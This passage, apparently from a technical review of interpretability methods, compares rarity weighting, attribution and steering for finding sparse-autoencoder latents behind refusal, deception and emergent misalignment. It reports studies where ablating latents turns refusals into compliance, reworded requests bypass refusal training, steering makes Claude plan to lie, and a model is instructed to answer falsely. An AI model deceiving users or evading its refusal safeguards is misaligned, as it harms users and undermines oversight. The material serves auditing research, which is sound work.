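However, these findings don't show that safety-relevant behaviors depend on dense latents. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and none of the kinds they identified corresponds to a safety behavior.

Swain and Dutta (2026) give a more direct example in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of one of the model's processing steps from that step's input. On a set of about 86,000 harmful and harmless prompts, one latent for Gemma-2-2B was among the 100 most active on 69% of the prompts the model refused and on 41% of the harmless ones, so its IDF over those two groups would be at most 0.9. Swain and Dutta cite it as an example of the general-purpose latents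 that a comparison of frequencies wrongly selects. But when they set 50 candidate latents to zero, one at a time, this one had the largest effect, turning 81% of the tested refusals into compliance.

So a latent can be common and still necessary for refusal, at least on these prompts. It may be much rarer in ordinary conversation. The model is also a base model, not trained to follow instructions, and it often "refuses" only by deflecting or repeating the prompt.

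### Refusal is rare in some corpora and common in others

The same prompts can give a refusal latent different weights in different models. Qwen3-8B refused 36.8% of Swain and Dutta's prompts, and Gemma-2-2B refused 22.9%. A latent active on every refused prompt and no others would have an IDF of 1.0 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma, both far below the 6.9 in the earlier example of ordinary conversations.

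An SAE's training corpus also affects whether it has a refusal latent to weight. The chat-trained SAE in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* had a latent that was active on the chat markers at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest latent in the SAE trained on the Pile was broader and often responded to harmful words, such as "bomb". The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

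The researchers suspect that the Pile contains plenty of harmful text but few harmful instructions. Using the chat SAE with frequencies from the Pile would cause a different problem, because latents that respond to chat markers would look rare even if they were active in every chat. This problem may also have affected the list for "gold".

Training the SAE on chats and counting how often each latent fires in ordinary conversations largely avoids these problems. But if the model's users often make harmful requests, refusals will be common in those conversations, and rarity weighting will rank refusal latents lower even with the right reference corpus.

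### One refusal, several latents

A refusal can also involve several latents, most of them active in other situations too. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied Qwen3-1.7B on factual questions that it often can't answer. The model refused 147 of them, nearly always with an opening like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and gave wrong answers to 402. Kazei found the direction that best separated refusals from wrong answers just before the model began its reply, then used an SAE to see which latents contributed to that direction.

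No single latent represented refusal. The main latents involved represented different aspects of its tone and wording: the opening word "As", hedging about the present moment, official language such as "hereby" and "respectfully", polite words such as "may" and "please", and apologies. The table shows how often three of them were active before refusals and before wrong answers. The last two columns are weights calculated from those rates over the 549 questions.

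| Latent | Active before refusals | Active before wrong answers | IDF | Relevance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening "As" | 100% | 49% | 0.47 | 5.7 |
| Official language | 97% | 40% | 0.59 | 3.8 |
| Hedging | 82% | 12% | 1.18 | 3.5 |

The opening latent is the only one that Kazei showed could produce the start of a refusal, but IDF ranks it last. Steering with it changed the most likely first word to a refusal opening on all 30 questions tested. The apology latent was active before 97% of refusals, but steering with it never made the model begin with "Sorry" or "Oops" in 60 attempts. The relevance weight, which uses the labels, ranks the opening latent first.

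Even the opening latent didn't control the whole refusal. Only about 30% of the steered replies were refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing its activations, produced refusals 37% of the time. The latent seems to control how the reply begins rather than whether the model admits ignorance.

In these refusals, the model declines because it doesn't know the answer, and Kazei didn't test whether safety refusals use the same direction. The frequencies come from hard questions, so all three latents could be rare in ordinary conversation.

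Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of harmful requests, of questions too vague to answer, and of requests that treat the model as a person. They scored each latent by the share of refused prompts that activated it minus the share of harmless, answered prompts that did. This score is the offer weight without its second factor, so it doesn't reward rarity for its own sake.

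A small group of latents ranked high for many kinds of refusal, and a larger group ranked high for only one or a few. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B with the ten best latents for each kind. Without steering, the model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones in the test set. Steering raised refusals to 71–100% of harmful prompts and 65–100% of harmless ones, depending on the kind of refusal the latents came from. Steering with random latents had much weaker effects.

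IDF would weight the tail more heavily than the core. If each of the 11 kinds of refusal occurred in one conversation in 1,000, without overlap, a core latent active on all of them would have an IDF of 4.5, and a tail latent active on only one would have an IDF of 6.9. Joad and colleagues argue that the core explains why steering toward any kind of refusal has similar effects, while the tail mainly affects how the model words the refusal. If so, rarity weighting would emphasize the wording of a refusal over the decision to refuse. An auditor who wants to know why the model gave one particular kind of refusal might still prefer the tail.

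### Splitting and absorption

An SAE can also represent the same concept at several levels of detail. In the earlier flattery example, a larger SAE divided one latent into ten, which is called feature splitting. A single dictionary can contain both the broad latent and the narrow ones. Sun and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-2B for next tokens that begin with "c", active on 14% of tokens, and another for next tokens that begin with "cu", active on 0.6%. Counted over tokens, their IDFs are 2.0 and 5.1, although the second is a special case of the first.

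Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has one latent for refusals and another for refusals to give medical advice. Every medical refusal should activate both, but training penalizes the SAE for using many latents at once. The SAE can activate only the medical latent if it adds the general refusal direction to that latent's direction. The general latent then still looks like a refusal latent, but it misses every medical refusal.

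Both splitting and absorption conflict with the independence assumption behind the relevance weight. With splitting, two latents can give false alarms on the same conversations. Suppose that, among conversations without a refusal, the broad refusal latent is active on 1% and the medical latent on 0.1%, always together with the broad one. If the two were independent, they would both be active on only 0.001% of these conversations, rather than 0.1%, so a score that adds their weights overstates the evidence for refusal by a factor of 100. With absorption, the two latents are never active together, so the score for a medical refusal includes the medical latent's weight but not the broad latent's.

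When an auditor ranks latents one at a time, splitting puts the narrow latent above the broad one because the narrow one is rarer. Absorption removes the broad latent from the list for a medical refusal, so the auditor may conclude that the transcript is only about medicine.

Kazei mentions both as risks for his refusal latents, because his SAE reproduced only about half of the variation in the activations he studied. But he didn't measure how often either occurred, so it isn't clear how much they distort weights for refusal.

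### Side effects of steering a refusal latent

If refusal shares latents with unrelated abilities, changing those latents should affect the abilities too. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tested this with Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They chose the latent that most reliably increased refusals from those active during one refusal of a dangerous request. They then held its activation at a fixed value and measured refusals on WildGuard and scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

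| Latent's activation | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not changed | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no test question that the steered model refused, so refusals don't explain its lower test scores. On MMLU, it became much more likely to choose answer C. Steering with a refusal latent in Llama 3.1 8B had similar side effects, lowering its GSM8K score from 78.9% to 60.7%.

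These losses may come from steering itself rather than from a latent shared by refusal and mathematics. In a control run by O'Brien and colleagues, steering with a latent for Western philosophy could lower the scores even more. Steering also keeps a latent strongly active at every token, however rare it normally is. The losses therefore provide little evidence about whether the refusal latent is normally common or shared.

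### Latents that could have been active

A latent can also matter because it is inactive. If a latent that normally leads to refusal stays at zero on a harmful request, the model may comply. Multiplying its activation by any weight still gives zero, so no such weight can put it on the list. The same is true of latents that drop out after a paraphrase. BM25 also gives a score of zero, because its saturation factor is zero when the activation is zero. About 99% of latents are inactive on any given prompt, so in the transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, roughly 422,000 latents all score zero.

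Ranking by IDF alone would separate them, but it gives every prompt the same order, so it couldn't identify which latent was missing from this one. Ablation can't identify it either, because setting a latent to zero has no effect if it is already zero.

Swain and Dutta use two quantities that can be large even when a latent is inactive:

$$\alpha = e\cdot\bar r \qquad\qquad \gamma = \sum_{s} |w_s|\,\bar a_s$$

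The first, $\alpha$, measures how strongly the prompt drives the latent by comparing the latent's encoder weights $e$ with the model's activations averaged over the prompt, $\bar r$. The second, $\gamma$, measures suppression by adding up the average activations $\bar a_s$ of the other latents that suppress this one, each multiplied by the strength of its effect, $|w_s|$. A harmful request drives a suppressed safety latent, but other latents keep it inactive, whereas a latent for bassoons is inactive because nothing drives it.

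Testing every latent would take too long, so Swain and Dutta first choose candidates using ordinary activations. For each latent, they multiply its average activation by the number of prompts that activate it, separately for refused and harmless prompts. The ratio of the two products is their measure of selectivity. They keep latents that have a ratio of at least 1.5 and are active on at least ten refused prompts. They then rank these by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average activations in units of standard deviation, and select the top 50. For Qwen3-8B, these steps reduced 35,831 latents to 1,080 and then to 50.

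The minimum of ten prompts mattered. When Swain and Dutta ranked latents only by the difference in average activation, all of the top 50 were active on just one to three refused prompts and no harmless ones. They treat these latents as artifacts of extreme rarity, but IDF would give them some of its highest weights.

The candidates were validated by setting each to zero on refused prompts where it was active. In five models, zeroing turned at least one refusal into compliance for 78% to 100% of the candidates, and zeroing the most influential candidate did so on 82.5% of the prompts tested. One changed refusal is weak evidence of a candidate's influence, but the largest effects are hard to dismiss. Repeating the search on a different set of harmful prompts also recovered many of the same latents. Selectivity didn't predict influence very well. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the candidate ranked 49th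 of 50 by Cohen's $d$ still changed 65% of refusals.

The final score multiplies drive, suppression and the share of refusals changed, $SC$:

$$\text{CAP} = z_\alpha\,z_\gamma\,SC$$

where $z_\alpha$ and $z_\gamma$ are the averages of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ over refused prompts, in standard deviations above or below the mean of the validated latents. This has an awkward consequence, since two negative numbers have a positive product. A latent one standard deviation below the mean on both gets the same score as a latent one above it on both, although Swain and Dutta intended the score to be high only when drive and suppression are both strong.

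Even so, the highest-scoring latents generally behaved as predicted. When a reworded request got past a model's refusal training, these latents tended to become less active, and the suppression on them increased. Restoring a single latent to its earlier activation rarely brought the refusal back, so one silent latent usually doesn't fully explain why the model failed to refuse.

The method finds latents that are active on some refused prompts and suppressed on others, but not latents that are always silent. An auditor using rarity weighting might therefore find a suppressed latent by ranking latents on transcripts where the model refused, but not on the transcript where it complied.

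### Latents for secrecy and deception

Some latents fit the assumption behind rarity weighting fairly well. In their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents for secrecy, for manipulating people, for biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and for treacherous turns, in which someone betrays others after gaining the upper hand. They also found latents for scam emails and for developing biological weapons. The secrecy latent was in the smallest dictionary, which had about one million latents, and the latents for manipulation, biding time and treacherous turns were in the largest.

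Some of these latents respond to a narrow idea across many topics, as an auditor would want. The top examples for the treacherous-turn latent included companies that add advertising once they dominate a market and prosecutors who break their word after a confession. When Templeton and colleagues held the secrecy latent at five times its highest observed activation, Claude planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user and keep a secret. This shows that the latent can affect behavior when it is unusually strong, but it doesn't show that Claude uses the latent when it lies unprompted.

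"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined a case in which Claude said something untrue, and the useful latent had a description less obviously tied to deception. When asked to forget a word, Claude claimed that it had, which is impossible for this kind of model. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. Strengthening it made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. The latent's top examples included people torn over ordinary choices, so it may be neither rare nor specific to deception.

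Swain and Dutta's results offer some support for looking at narrow latents. Of ten latents they interpreted in Gemma-2-2B, the one with the largest effect responded to requests for confidential information, and removing it changed 85% of the refusals tested. Removing the broadest latent, which covered nearly every category of harm, changed 49%. But Swain and Dutta tested each latent only on prompts where it was active, so the 85% applies to a narrower set of requests, and the broad latent could still account for more refusals in total.

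## Attribution and the gap between activation and causal effect

Swain and Dutta could ablate each of their 50 candidates, but a dictionary of two million latents is too large to ablate one latent at a time. Attribution instead estimates every latent's effect from one forward and one backward pass. The backward pass, which is also used in training, calculates how each number inside the model affects the result.

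### From ablation to attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing define a latent's effect through mean ablation. Let $x$ be the model's activations at one token and $d$ the latent's direction. The dot product $x\cdot d$ measures how far the activations reach along that direction, and $\bar x\cdot d$ is its average over many prompts. Mean ablation replaces the prompt's value with the average. The effect is the change in the loss $L$, which is minus the log-probability of the completion the model wrote:

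$$\Delta L = L(x\cdot d \leftarrow \bar x\cdot d) - L(x\cdot d)$$

If $\Delta L$ is positive, the completion becomes less likely without the latent, so the latent helped to produce it. Attribution estimates $\Delta L$ with the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $x$:

$$\delta = -(g\cdot d)\,\bigl((x-\bar x)\cdot d\bigr)$$

The gradient term measures how much the loss changes per unit along the direction, and the other term measures how many units the ablation would remove. Suppose the loss falls by 0.2 per unit, and the activation on the prompt is 5 units above average. The attribution is 1, so ablating the latent should lower the completion's log-probability by about 1, which divides its probability by about 2.7. A latent 50 units above average gets an attribution of zero if the rest of the model doesn't use it. A latent at its average value also gets zero, even if changing it could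 have a large effect.

The gradient alone would rank this last latent highly. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend using gradients to find latents that could produce a completion if someone increased their activation, and attribution to find the latents that did produce it.

The attribution formula leaves out the SAE's encoder, so a latent can get a high attribution even when its activation is zero, because $x\cdot d$ can still be far from average. Since the latents' directions overlap, some of that score may come from a neighboring latent.

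### When the estimate fails

Attribution assumes that the gradient stays about the same between a latent's value on the prompt and its average value. Suppose a later part of the model turns a latent's value $v$ into $1/(1+e^{-v})$, which levels off near 1. At $v = 6$, the output is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. Attribution predicts that returning $v$ to an average of 0 would lower the output by 0.015, but the output would fall by 0.498. A latent can therefore look unimportant because it is so active that small changes in its value barely affect the output.

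In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured attribution errors for the five components with the largest true effects in each of 14 combinations of model and task. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. In GPT-2, the component with the seventh-largest effect ranked 27th by attribution.

Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change. If $u$ is the change in activations and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, the largest missing term is

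$$\tfrac12\,u^{\top}Hu$$

Computing this term takes one more backward pass. Adding the term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases and roughly doubled it in the other. On factual recall, errors of 36% to 66% remained. Zhang and Wang mainly tested attention heads and neurons, so the errors for single latents could be smaller or larger. At the least, researchers should ablate the latents at the top of an attribution list before relying on it.

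### Attribution on misaligned completions

In a December 2025 study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing started with a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They sampled it repeatedly on the same prompts until they had 35 pairs of completions, each with one misaligned and one aligned. For each latent, they subtracted its attribution for the aligned completion from its attribution for the misaligned one and averaged the difference over the tokens of the prompts.

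Both completions in a pair follow the same prompt, so the activations over that prompt are identical. Only the gradients differ:

$$\delta_{\text{mis}} - \delta_{\text{al}} = -\bigl((g_{\text{mis}}-g_{\text{al}})\cdot d\bigr)\,\bigl((x-\bar x)\cdot d\bigr)$$

A score that uses only the prompt's activations, with or without IDF, would give both completions the same list of latents.

Many of the top 100 latents by attribution looked relevant. The words closest to their directions included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hacker". The researchers tested each latent by steering the misaligned model away from it and a separate aligned model toward it, and GPT-5 graded the results. For comparison, they also tested the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the two models. More of the latents selected by attribution changed the behavior, in both steering directions, and their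 average effect was larger. The same was true in a second case, with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes wrongly approved of users' beliefs.

This is good evidence that attribution makes a better shortlist than a comparison of two models. It is weaker evidence about the gradient itself, because the lists also differed in what they compared, completions in one and models in the other. A better shortlist may still not be useful. In Pando, the auditor did no better with latents ranked by attribution than with no tool.

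Steering in both directions is becoming a common check. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) selects latents that can induce emergent misalignment in the original model and repair it in the misaligned one, and Vetter and colleagues also steered in both directions. But a direction may change behavior only because it is disruptive or makes the model oppose the user, as *SteerCheck* (2026) points out. Comparing it with random directions rules out less than it seems to, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one being tested.

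### The "provocative" latent

Steering with the political argument latent that ranked first on both attribution lists increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call this latent the "provocative" feature, and the words closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil".

An auditor who expects safety features to be narrow could easily miss this one. A search of latent descriptions for "misalignment" or "flattery" would skip a latent described as political argument. Multiplying attributions by IDF would lower its rank if it is common, though the study doesn't report its frequency. The latent would also make a poor alarm, since it would presumably activate on many newspaper columns.

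However, narrow latents can still be important when a broad one tops the list. Steering with this broad latent made the model "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary", and a grader might call such text misaligned mainly because of its tone. That could explain the 53% without explaining why the model gives subtly wrong health advice. The attributions are harder to dismiss, because they come from completions that the model wrote without steering. Most likely, a general tendency toward extreme content contributes to both behaviors, alongside narrower latents such as the one for "fraudulent".

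### What activations and outputs leave open

Guo and colleagues proved in October 2026 that a model's activations and outputs together don't generally determine what an intervention would do. Suppose a model has only two internal numbers, and two prompts set them to (0, 0) and (1, 0), with outputs of 0 and 1. The output might equal the first number, or it might equal the first number plus 100 times the second. Both rules fit the data, but raising the second number by one would change the output by 0 under the first rule and by 100 under the other.

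The general result has the same structure. Let $H$ be the activations on a prompt, $F(H)$ the output, and $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention makes to the activations. The intervention's attribution is its average first-order effect:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\bigr]$$

Let $V$ contain every direction that can be built from differences between the activations of observed prompts. Choose any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to all of $V$, and any observed prompt $x_1$. Then the function

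$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x_1)$$

gives the same output as $F$ on every observed prompt. Every correlation, rank test and difference of means is therefore the same for both functions. But the attribution under $F_\zeta$ is $\alpha + \bar u\cdot\zeta$, where $\bar u$ is the average change that the intervention makes. If $\bar u$ points even slightly outside $V$, some choice of $\zeta$ makes the attribution equal to any number, positive or negative.

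In Guo and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of the typical steering change lay outside $V$. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, and no such group had more than eleven prompts, so $V$ had at most ten dimensions. A large and varied set of prompts would cover more directions, so less of the steering change would fall outside $V$.

A simpler argument shows that IDF can't determine a latent's effect on the output, however large the corpus. An SAE takes its input from one layer. Replacing all the later layers would leave every latent's activations on the reference corpus unchanged, along with every document frequency and IDF, but it could completely change the latents' effects on the output. The same is true of TF-IDF and BM25, which don't use the later layers either. The relevance weight has the same limitation, but showing this requires Guo and colleagues' theorem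 because the weight uses labels as well as activations.

Their toy example $H = (X, X)$ shows how this could happen with latents. Two latents always have the same activation, but only the second affects the output. They have the same density, the same IDF and the same correlation with the output, but steering with the first doesn't change the output. Computing the gradient separates them immediately, whereas more data would separate them only if some prompt activated one without the other.

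Activation-based scores may still be useful in practice, because they could track causal effects fairly well in real models. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### Three reasons for the gap

To measure the gap, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe, a straight line that predicts the output from a latent's activation. The line implies that an intervention will change the output by some amount $\rho$. The difference between this prediction and the attribution is exactly

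$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The Stein residual $s$ is the error from using a slope measured across prompts in place of the model's average gradient. The omitted-variable term $c$ arises when other activations vary with the latent but the intervention doesn't change them. The edit–gradient covariance $e$ arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together.

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column follows from the functions.

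| Source of the gap | Activation | Output | Intervention | Line predicts | Attribution | True average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | $x = -1$ or $1$ | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $c$ | $X$ and an exact copy | The copy | Add 1 to $X$ only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $e$ | $x = 0$ or $2$ | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the line happens to be right and the attribution is twice as large as it should be. Guo and colleagues' theorem concerns first-order effects, so a gap between a probe and the attribution doesn't by itself show that the attribution is more accurate.

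### Why rare latents are harder to judge from averages

The covariance term is the one most closely tied to rarity. Let $z$ be a latent's activation at one position and $\Gamma$ the gradient of the output along its direction. The attribution of setting the latent to zero is

$$\alpha = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma]}_{M} \;\; \underbrace{-\,\operatorname{cov}(z,\Gamma)}_{C}$$

$M$ uses only averages, while $C$ depends on whether the model is more sensitive to the latent on the prompts that activate it.

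Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 whenever it is active, and the gradient is 5 on those prompts and 0.1 on all others. If the latent is active on half of the prompts, $M$ is −1.28 and $C$ is −1.23, so the averages capture about half of the effect. If it is active on one prompt in 1,000, $M$ is −0.0001 and $C$ is −0.0049. The averages then miss 98% of the effect, because the average gradient comes almost entirely from prompts where the latent is inactive.

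Guo and colleagues express the ratio of the two terms as

$$\frac{|C|}{|M|} = |\operatorname{corr}(z,\Gamma)|\cdot \mathrm{CV}(z)\cdot \mathrm{CV}(\Gamma)$$

where CV is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. For a latent that is always equally strong when active, $\mathrm{CV}(z) = \sqrt{N/n - 1}$, and $N/n$ is the ratio whose logarithm is the IDF. An IDF of 6.9 corresponds to a CV of about 32. Rarity doesn't force $C$ to dominate, since the correlation may be tiny, but it makes this possible. The latents with the highest IDFs are therefore the ones for which it matters most to compute gradients on the prompts where they are active.

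### Results from four models

Guo and colleagues tested SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,755 held-out prompts. They chose latents with FDFI, a statistical method that ranks latents by importance while allowing for correlations between them. They set each latent to zero and compared the actual change in the correct answer's log-probability with the changes predicted by the gradient on that prompt and by the probe. They measured prediction errors in standard deviations of the log-probability.

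| Model | Pairs of latent and task where $C$ exceeds $M$ | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52% | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 34% | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's sign accuracy of 17% to 35% is below chance partly because of the scoring. The probe uses only the last token of the prompt, so when a latent is active only on earlier tokens, it predicts no change, which counts as a wrong sign. Average error is a fairer comparison. The gradient does better on that measure too, though only by about a factor of two on the Gemma models.

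A probe that averages over all tokens, as TF-IDF scores often do, mostly avoids this problem. In a further analysis, such probes almost never predicted zero, but their predictions still differed in sign from the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. The predictions also tended to be several times larger than the attribution.

Attribution was almost exact for very small steering steps, while the probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. When the researchers steered by a latent's highest observed activation, attribution still had the right sign at least 93% of the time. At five times that strength, it was off by more than half for most of the FDFI latents. Researchers often steer at such strengths (Templeton and colleagues held the secrecy latent at five times its maximum), so attribution may be a poor guide to the effects of strong steering.

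The choice of score also changed which latents looked important. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that FDFI ranked first out of 39 raised this to 35.3%, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but a broader test supports the same conclusion. They chose sets of up to ten latents on some prompts and ablated them on others, for 28 combinations of model and task. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23, but the average advantage over FDFI was within the margin of error.

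Part of this advantage comes from selecting the attribution sets to maximize the same kind of effect that the test measured. A larger effect on an answer also isn't always more useful.

The eleven tasks include naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, and adding and subtracting, all with short answers known in advance. None involves safety behaviors such as refusal or deception, and Guo and colleagues didn't test IDF or any other rarity weight. The theorem also applies to safety behaviors, but the percentages may not.

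### Reading deception and producing it

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, September 2026) compares the latents that a deception probe reads with the ones that affect the model's answers. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. They ranked 16,384 latents by how closely their directions matched that of a probe that reads from the model's activations whether a statement is true, and again by the average size of the gradient of the model's "True" or "False" answer. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings.

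They then ablated sets of 16 latents and counted how often the answer changed.

| How the 16 latents were chosen | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the probe, combined with activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both the probe and gradient lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Match with the probe only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

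The latents that best matched the probe affected its reading considerably but had little effect on the answer. Choosing latents by gradient alone did no better, probably because many of those with large gradients were barely active. Attribution handles this case by multiplying the gradient by the change in activation, but the study didn't include that combination.

The most effective set of latents was chosen without the model's gradients. It came from activations and a probe trained on labels, which are kinds of evidence that Guo and colleagues say can't determine a causal effect. Such evidence may still often lead to the right answer, even though it can't guarantee it. Here the probe's direction did have a causal effect, since removing it entirely changed 18.1% of answers, about as many as removing the 16 latents that contributed most to the probe's reading. If the direction had had no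 effect on the model, the same method would presumably have found latents with no effect.

Ablating the latents from both lists changed some of the model's answers but didn't make it honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents seem to make the model more likely to say "True", whether or not that is a lie. An auditor who saw only that 12% of a deceptive model's answers had changed might wrongly conclude that these latents cause deception.

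Attribution can also go wrong if researchers compute it through a probe instead of the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from latents in GPT-2 Small, then applied three attribution methods to the probes. For a small neural-network probe, the methods' rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of each latent's effect on the model. The methods also failed to predict the direction of the effect. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. These methods explained the probe's predictions, and the model may use the same latents differently.

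### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that mainly detect something in the input from latents that mainly promote something in the output. For each latent, they list the 20 tokens its direction most favors. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they turn the latent up on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how much more likely the highest-ranked token from the list becomes.

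Few latents in Gemma 2 had both a high input score and a high output score. One latent was active on the word "primary" and favored the same word, but steering with it produced "school school school", as if the model were continuing from "primary". Steering with another latent, which had an input score of zero and a high output score, made the model write fluently about hair. High input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of late ones. A score based on activation, such as TF-IDF, could therefore rank a latent like the "primary" one highly even though it is nearly useless for steering.

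On AxBench, a standard test of steering, SAEs had previously scored 0.191 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and 0.140 at a later one. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave 0.546 and 0.470. The claim of a two- to threefold improvement compares these scores with the earlier ones. But Arad and colleagues' own runs without the filter already scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter alone improved the scores by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. Each concept in the test comes with one latent, so filtering out latents also removes the concepts that were hard to steer. Prompting the model instead scored about 1.07.

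The output score is easy to compute and needs no examples of a behavior, so it is a useful filter before steering. But it measures a latent's effect on a neutral prompt, so it doesn't show what the latent did in a particular transcript. It also depends on the latent favoring recognizable tokens, which a latent for deceiving people might not do.

Guo and colleagues write that scores based on activations and outputs "remain useful for finding candidate features", but they argue that claims about what an intervention will do should rest on evidence about that intervention. IDF could help find such candidates when nobody yet knows what behavior to look for, because OpenAI's method and contrast sets both need examples with and without the behavior.

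## Rarity weights computed from attribution scores

IDF depends on how many texts activate a latent. Attribution scores make it possible to count how many behaviors the latent influences instead. A latent that affects only lies is rare by this count, even if it is active in every conversation. Unlike IDF, the count also depends on the model's later layers.

### Inverse cluster attribution

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, describe a method of this kind that they first released in 2024. It ranks neurons, the model's own units, instead of SAE latents, and it looks for knowledge instead of behaviors. For each question, it takes five steps:

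1. Turn the question into a multiple-choice one, so that even a long answer becomes a single letter, and put it into three differently worded prompts.
2. Raise each neuron from zero to its actual value in 16 steps, and multiply that value by the average gradient of the correct letter's probability. Add up the results for the three prompts and divide by the total for all neurons.
3. Put every neuron that scores more than 20% of the highest score into the question's cluster.
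4. Multiply each neuron's score by its inverse cluster attribution.
5. Keep the 20 neurons with the highest products, then remove "common neurons", which belong to more than 30% of all clusters.

The inverse cluster attribution is an IDF with clusters in place of documents:

$$\text{ica}_j = \log\frac{|C|}{c_j+1}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of clusters and $c_j$ is the number that contain neuron $j$.

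To test the method, Chen and colleagues set the selected neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero. They measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed for the question used to select the neurons and for unrelated questions. The questions came from two datasets, one covering six school subjects and the other containing factual questions in six languages.

| Neurons selected by | Subjects, target | Subjects, unrelated | Languages, target | Languages, unrelated |
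|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution only | −82.8% | −74.1% | −81.6% | −36.9% |
| Attribution × inverse cluster attribution | −59.3% | −33.6% | −71.5% | −8.4% |
| The same, without common neurons | −27.7% | −5.0% | −56.2% | +1.6% |

Each correction selected neurons that were more specific but less important to the target question. For school subjects, the inverse term cut the damage to unrelated questions by more than half and the damage to the target question by over a quarter. Removing common neurons left only about 13 of the 20, so some of the last row's smaller effect may come from ablating fewer neurons. The common neurons promoted things like option letters, punctuation and the names of months. A neuron that promotes the letter B has little to do with biology, but the model must still produce a letter to answer the question.

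*Darkness Visible* (2026) shows why attribution lists may need such a correction. On 20 prompts about different facts, it repeats the older attribution method that Chen and colleagues adapted, and eight neurons each rank in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. With one cluster per prompt, their weights would be between 0 and 0.16, so they would rank lower on every list. But zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the target answer by an average of eight percentage points. Rarity weighting can't fix an attribution that is wrong about whether a neuron raises or lowers that probability.

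A later method scored higher than this one without using a rarity weight. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared how often each neuron was active when the model answered according to a value, such as openness to change, and when it answered according to the opposite value. They amplified or suppressed the neurons that differed most, and a language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 on how strongly they expressed the value. Their method scored 0.10 to 0.62 points higher than Chen and colleagues' in all 16 combinations of model and value. However, the ratings didn't measure side effects, which the inverse term is meant to reduce, and Chen and colleagues designed their method for questions with a correct answer.

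### How coarse the count is

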